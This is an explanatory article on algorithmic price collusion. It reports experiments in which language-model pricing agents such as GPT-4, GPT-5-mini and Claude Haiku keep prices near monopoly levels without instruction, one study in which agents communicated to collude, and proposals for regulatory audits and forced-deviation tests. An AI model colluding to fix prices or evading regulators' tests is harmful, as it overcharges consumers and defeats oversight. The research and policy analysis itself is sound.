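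Forcing a price cut would not reveal any punishment by the second seller, which never reacts to anything. The first seller's learning program does lower its price when undercut, but because doing so immediately raises its profit, not to discourage undercutting. Its response could still be seen as working like a threat, since the second seller could earn almost 1 by always charging slightly less than its rival if the program did not follow it down. Even so, a law against programs that contain threats would be hard to apply to either seller.

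Hartline, Long and Zhang proposed checking for missed profits instead of threats. For each price a seller charged, an auditor asks whether it would have earned more by charging some other price in all of those rounds. The seller's calibrated regret is the average gain it missed. If both sellers' calibrated regret shrinks towards zero, prices must become competitive. In the example, the first seller passes, but the second fails badly because it earned 0.37 per round when it could have earned nearly 1 by always charging slightly less than its rival. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) argues, in reply to Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, that an audit would catch the seller that manipulates the other.

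The audit would also catch two sellers that use grim trigger to sustain a high price, since each passes up an immediate gain in every round. But a seller that prices badly for innocent reasons would also fail, and the auditor needs a good estimate of what customers would have bought at prices nobody charged.

### Language models that fear price wars

A firm can let a language model set prices straight away because the model needs no long training period in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents play 300 rounds in the standard market. Each agent saw up to 100 rounds of history and the plans it had written in the previous round. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation.

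The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. In the first, they repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. In the second, they pointed out that a seller usually sells more by charging less than its competitor. Prices were above the competitive level with both versions, but considerably higher with the first, which brought profits close to a monopolist's.

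To find out why, Fish and colleagues searched the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans for mentions of a price war. They found 239, of which 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. This is only a correlation, and a model's stated reason may not be its real one, so the researchers rewound each run to an early round, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the agent choose a price again. Prices rose by an average of 0.039, about 9 per cent of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

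The replacement also erased the agent's other notes, which could have affected its choice. When the researchers inserted sentences about undercutting instead, prices fell by 0.038. Both versions erased the same notes, so the difference between them, 0.077, is better evidence that the content of the plan mattered.

A price war might not have followed even if the agents feared one. Fish and colleagues also measured how each agent's price depended on its rival's previous price. Under the first set of instructions, when a rival cut its price by 10 cents, the agent cut its own by about 1 cent in the next round, and the effect faded by about half in each round after that. The response was weaker under the second set.

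A rough calculation suggests that such a response would not deter price cuts. If both sellers charge 1.80 and one cuts to 1.70 for a round, it gains about 2.8 per 100 customers. The rival's later cuts add up to about 2 cents and cost the first seller only about 1.1. However, the estimate comes from ordinary price fluctuations, and the agents might have reacted more strongly to a large, deliberate cut. Forcing such a cut would have shown whether they do.

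GPT-4 is now an old model, but Fish and colleagues report similar results with GPT-5.2. Their agents could communicate only through prices. In a separate experiment by Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulated businesses, language models could communicate in other ways and did so to collude.

### Patience and the number of sellers

If punishment keeps prices high, it should not deter a seller that ignores the future. Keppo and colleagues tested this in the standard market with agents based on an openly available DeepSeek model. Each agent's instructions gave its discount factor, which was 0.95 for a patient agent and 0 for an impatient one. They ran each pairing ten times.

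| Pairing | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| Two patient, but only one sees its rival's past prices | 7% |
| Two impatient agents | about 0% |

The sellers did better than the percentages suggest. At these prices, the two patient agents earned about 90 per cent of the possible extra profit, and the mixed pair earned about half.

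Keppo and colleagues derived their predictions from a model in which both sellers play grim trigger. The model predicts the direction of the fall from 22 to 10 per cent, but the remaining 10 per cent is hard to reconcile with it. Collusion in the model requires both sellers to be patient enough, and no threat of future punishment can influence an agent with a δ of 0.

The prices in a typical run suggest another explanation. The patient agent charged about 1.65 and the impatient one about 1.60. The impatient agent would have made the most immediate profit by responding with a price of about 1.55, so it was charging too much even by its own instructions. The mistake was easy to overlook because it cost the agent only about 1 per cent of its profit. At least part of the high price therefore came from poor optimisation, which the patient agent could exploit by charging more itself.

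The researchers repeated some of the tests with GPT-5-mini. Two patient agents charged an average of 2.31, or 57 per cent above the competitive price. This is so far above the monopoly price that Δ would be only about 0.14. With one patient and one impatient agent, the average was 2.00, still above the monopoly price. Two impatient agents charged 1.05, barely above cost. The instruction about patience clearly affected prices, but deterrence alone would not explain the pattern. The researchers did not impose grim trigger on the agents, and they state that their experiments do not identify how the agents collude.

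They also found that instructing two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion lowered their price to 1.04. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had found that a written prohibition did little to stop GPT-5 Mini from dividing a market. The studies used different markets and wording, so they do not contradict each other. However, a firm is unlikely to keep an instruction that removes almost all of its profit, and an authority may be unable to check whether the firm has kept it.

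The DeepSeek agents took longer to settle when there were more sellers. Three patient agents charged 2.00, four charged 1.63, and five did not settle within 1,000 rounds. Keppo and colleagues report prices 36, 11 and 3 per cent above the competitive level for three, four and five sellers, but they used the competitive price for two sellers, 1.47, throughout. The competitive price falls as sellers are added, to about 1.37 for three, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. The agents' prices were about 46, 23 and 15 per cent above these levels, so extra sellers still made collusion harder but did not bring prices down to the competitive level.

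Pairing different kinds of software was more disruptive. A language model and a Q-learning program never settled on a stable price, and their prices ended 2 to 8 per cent above the competitive level. But pairing a larger DeepSeek model with a smaller one hardly reduced prices.

### Sellers that use different models

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) studied mixtures of current models in more detail. Each of the four sellers used the cheapest model from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek. Lee tested markets in which all four sellers used the same model, markets with two sellers on each of two models, and a market with all four models, running each one 20 times for 200 rounds. The table gives each model's profit measure in the markets where all four sellers used it. It also shows how often a seller using that model cut its price in the round after a rival newly undercut it, averaged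 over every market that included the model.

| Model | Δ in same-model markets | Cut after an undercut, rounds 2–30 | Cut after an undercut, later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.79 | 54% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.72 | 51% | 22% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.24 | 63% | 31% |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.15 | 23% | 30% |

In the later rounds, the most collusive models retaliated least, whereas they would be expected to retaliate most if retaliation were holding prices up. Lee concludes that once a market had settled, the sellers mostly did not retaliate.

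That doesn't rule out deterrence. Early retaliation may have discouraged later attempts. Each seller also had three rivals, and if each rival cuts its price one time in five, independently of the others, at least one does so about half the time. Most importantly, Lee counted every undercut of a cent or more that occurred during play but did not force any. Models that don't respond to a difference of a few cents might still respond to a large cut.

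In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, every seller kept its opening price of 3.00. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but each earned less than half of what it would have earned in open competition. A price war would have raised all their profits, so the threat of one cannot have kept them at 3.00. Any one of them could have earned about sixteen times as much by cutting its price to 1.79 while the others stayed at 3.00. GPT-5 nano's negative score has a similar cause, as its prices drifted, mostly to well above the monopoly level.

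The failure to retaliate also affected who profited. In markets shared by Gemini and DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers charged an average of 1.85 and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. Because of that small difference, each DeepSeek seller earned more than each Gemini seller, by 28 per cent of the gap between monopoly and competitive profit. Gemini opened at the highest price of any model and tended to keep prices high in mixed markets, yet it earned less than Claude and DeepSeek when paired with them. The study's models were small and had little or no reasoning time, so the ranking may not hold for larger ones.

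In Luo and colleagues' experiments, a language model whose earlier games had been more collusive tended to keep or restore high prices, even after a rival had exploited the model. A forced price cut should therefore come after the kind of history the agent will have in use, since an agent with no history may respond quite differently.

### Prohibiting the punishment itself

Competition law has generally focused on agreements between firms. In 2018, Harrington proposed that it should instead prohibit pricing programs that contain a collusive scheme of rewards and punishments. An authority could read the code, or feed the program invented price histories and record the prices it sets. The second method, a forced-deviation test, works even when reading the code doesn't help. Harrington later co-wrote *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI* (2020) with Calvano and colleagues, which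 proposed a direction for policy and called on computer scientists, economists and lawyers to work out the details.

A ban of this kind has to allow ordinary competition, in which sellers routinely respond to price cuts. In the standard market, a seller whose rival charges 1.66 maximises its immediate profit by charging 1.55. A tester who saw only that the seller had undercut its rival could mistake competition for punishment.

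The clearest evidence would come after the rival ended its price cut. Suppose the rival has returned to 1.92 and stayed there, but the program still charges 1.47. It earns 36.8 per 100 customers, when it could earn 41.2 by charging 1.66. If it consistently gives up profit like this after a rival's cut and at no other time, the most likely reason is that the low price discourages further cuts. However, a program that punishes mildly might never give up profit this way, and one that had learned badly might do so by accident.

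The proposal also assumes that high prices depend on punishments, so Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' sellers would pass the test while charging most of the monopoly price. A more practical problem is that small changes to a language model's instructions can change how it sets prices. A program could pass an authority's test and then behave differently after its owner edited one sentence.

It would also be difficult to decide whether to penalise the seller that led prices up or the one that gained most. As Lee points out, the leader gained least among the collusive models, and the one that gained most merely followed.

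### What current law covers

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and concerted practices that restrict competition. Under both, firms that agree to fix prices break the law whether people or programs carry out the agreement. Courts can infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence, but similar high prices alone do not prove one.

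Two sellers whose programs learn separately to punish undercutting have made no agreement in the usual sense. Calvano and colleagues wrote in 2020 that such tacit collusion would escape a policy that typically targets explicit agreements. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and does not mention agreement, but lawyers disagree about how far it covers conduct that each firm adopts on its own.

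Authorities have a better case when the firms share something, as in the US Department of Justice's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. According to Keppo and colleagues, the case targeted the sharing of information that could help competitors coordinate. They found that hiding one seller's price history from the other cut the price rise from 22 to 7 per cent, which gives some support to that approach.

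Not knowing how its software works may not protect a firm either. Daniel Glad, a senior criminal enforcement official at the Department of Justice, warned in a 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues that "'The model did it' is not compliance." The remark concerned whether a company has a serious compliance programme and did not make independent learning illegal.

The law also complicates the advice that the relay firms make their threats more effective by publishing their strategies in a form the other side can verify. Fish and colleagues report that the law firm Winston & Strawn advises companies not to disclose anything publicly about their pricing algorithms, because regulators or plaintiffs could treat the disclosure as communication with competitors.
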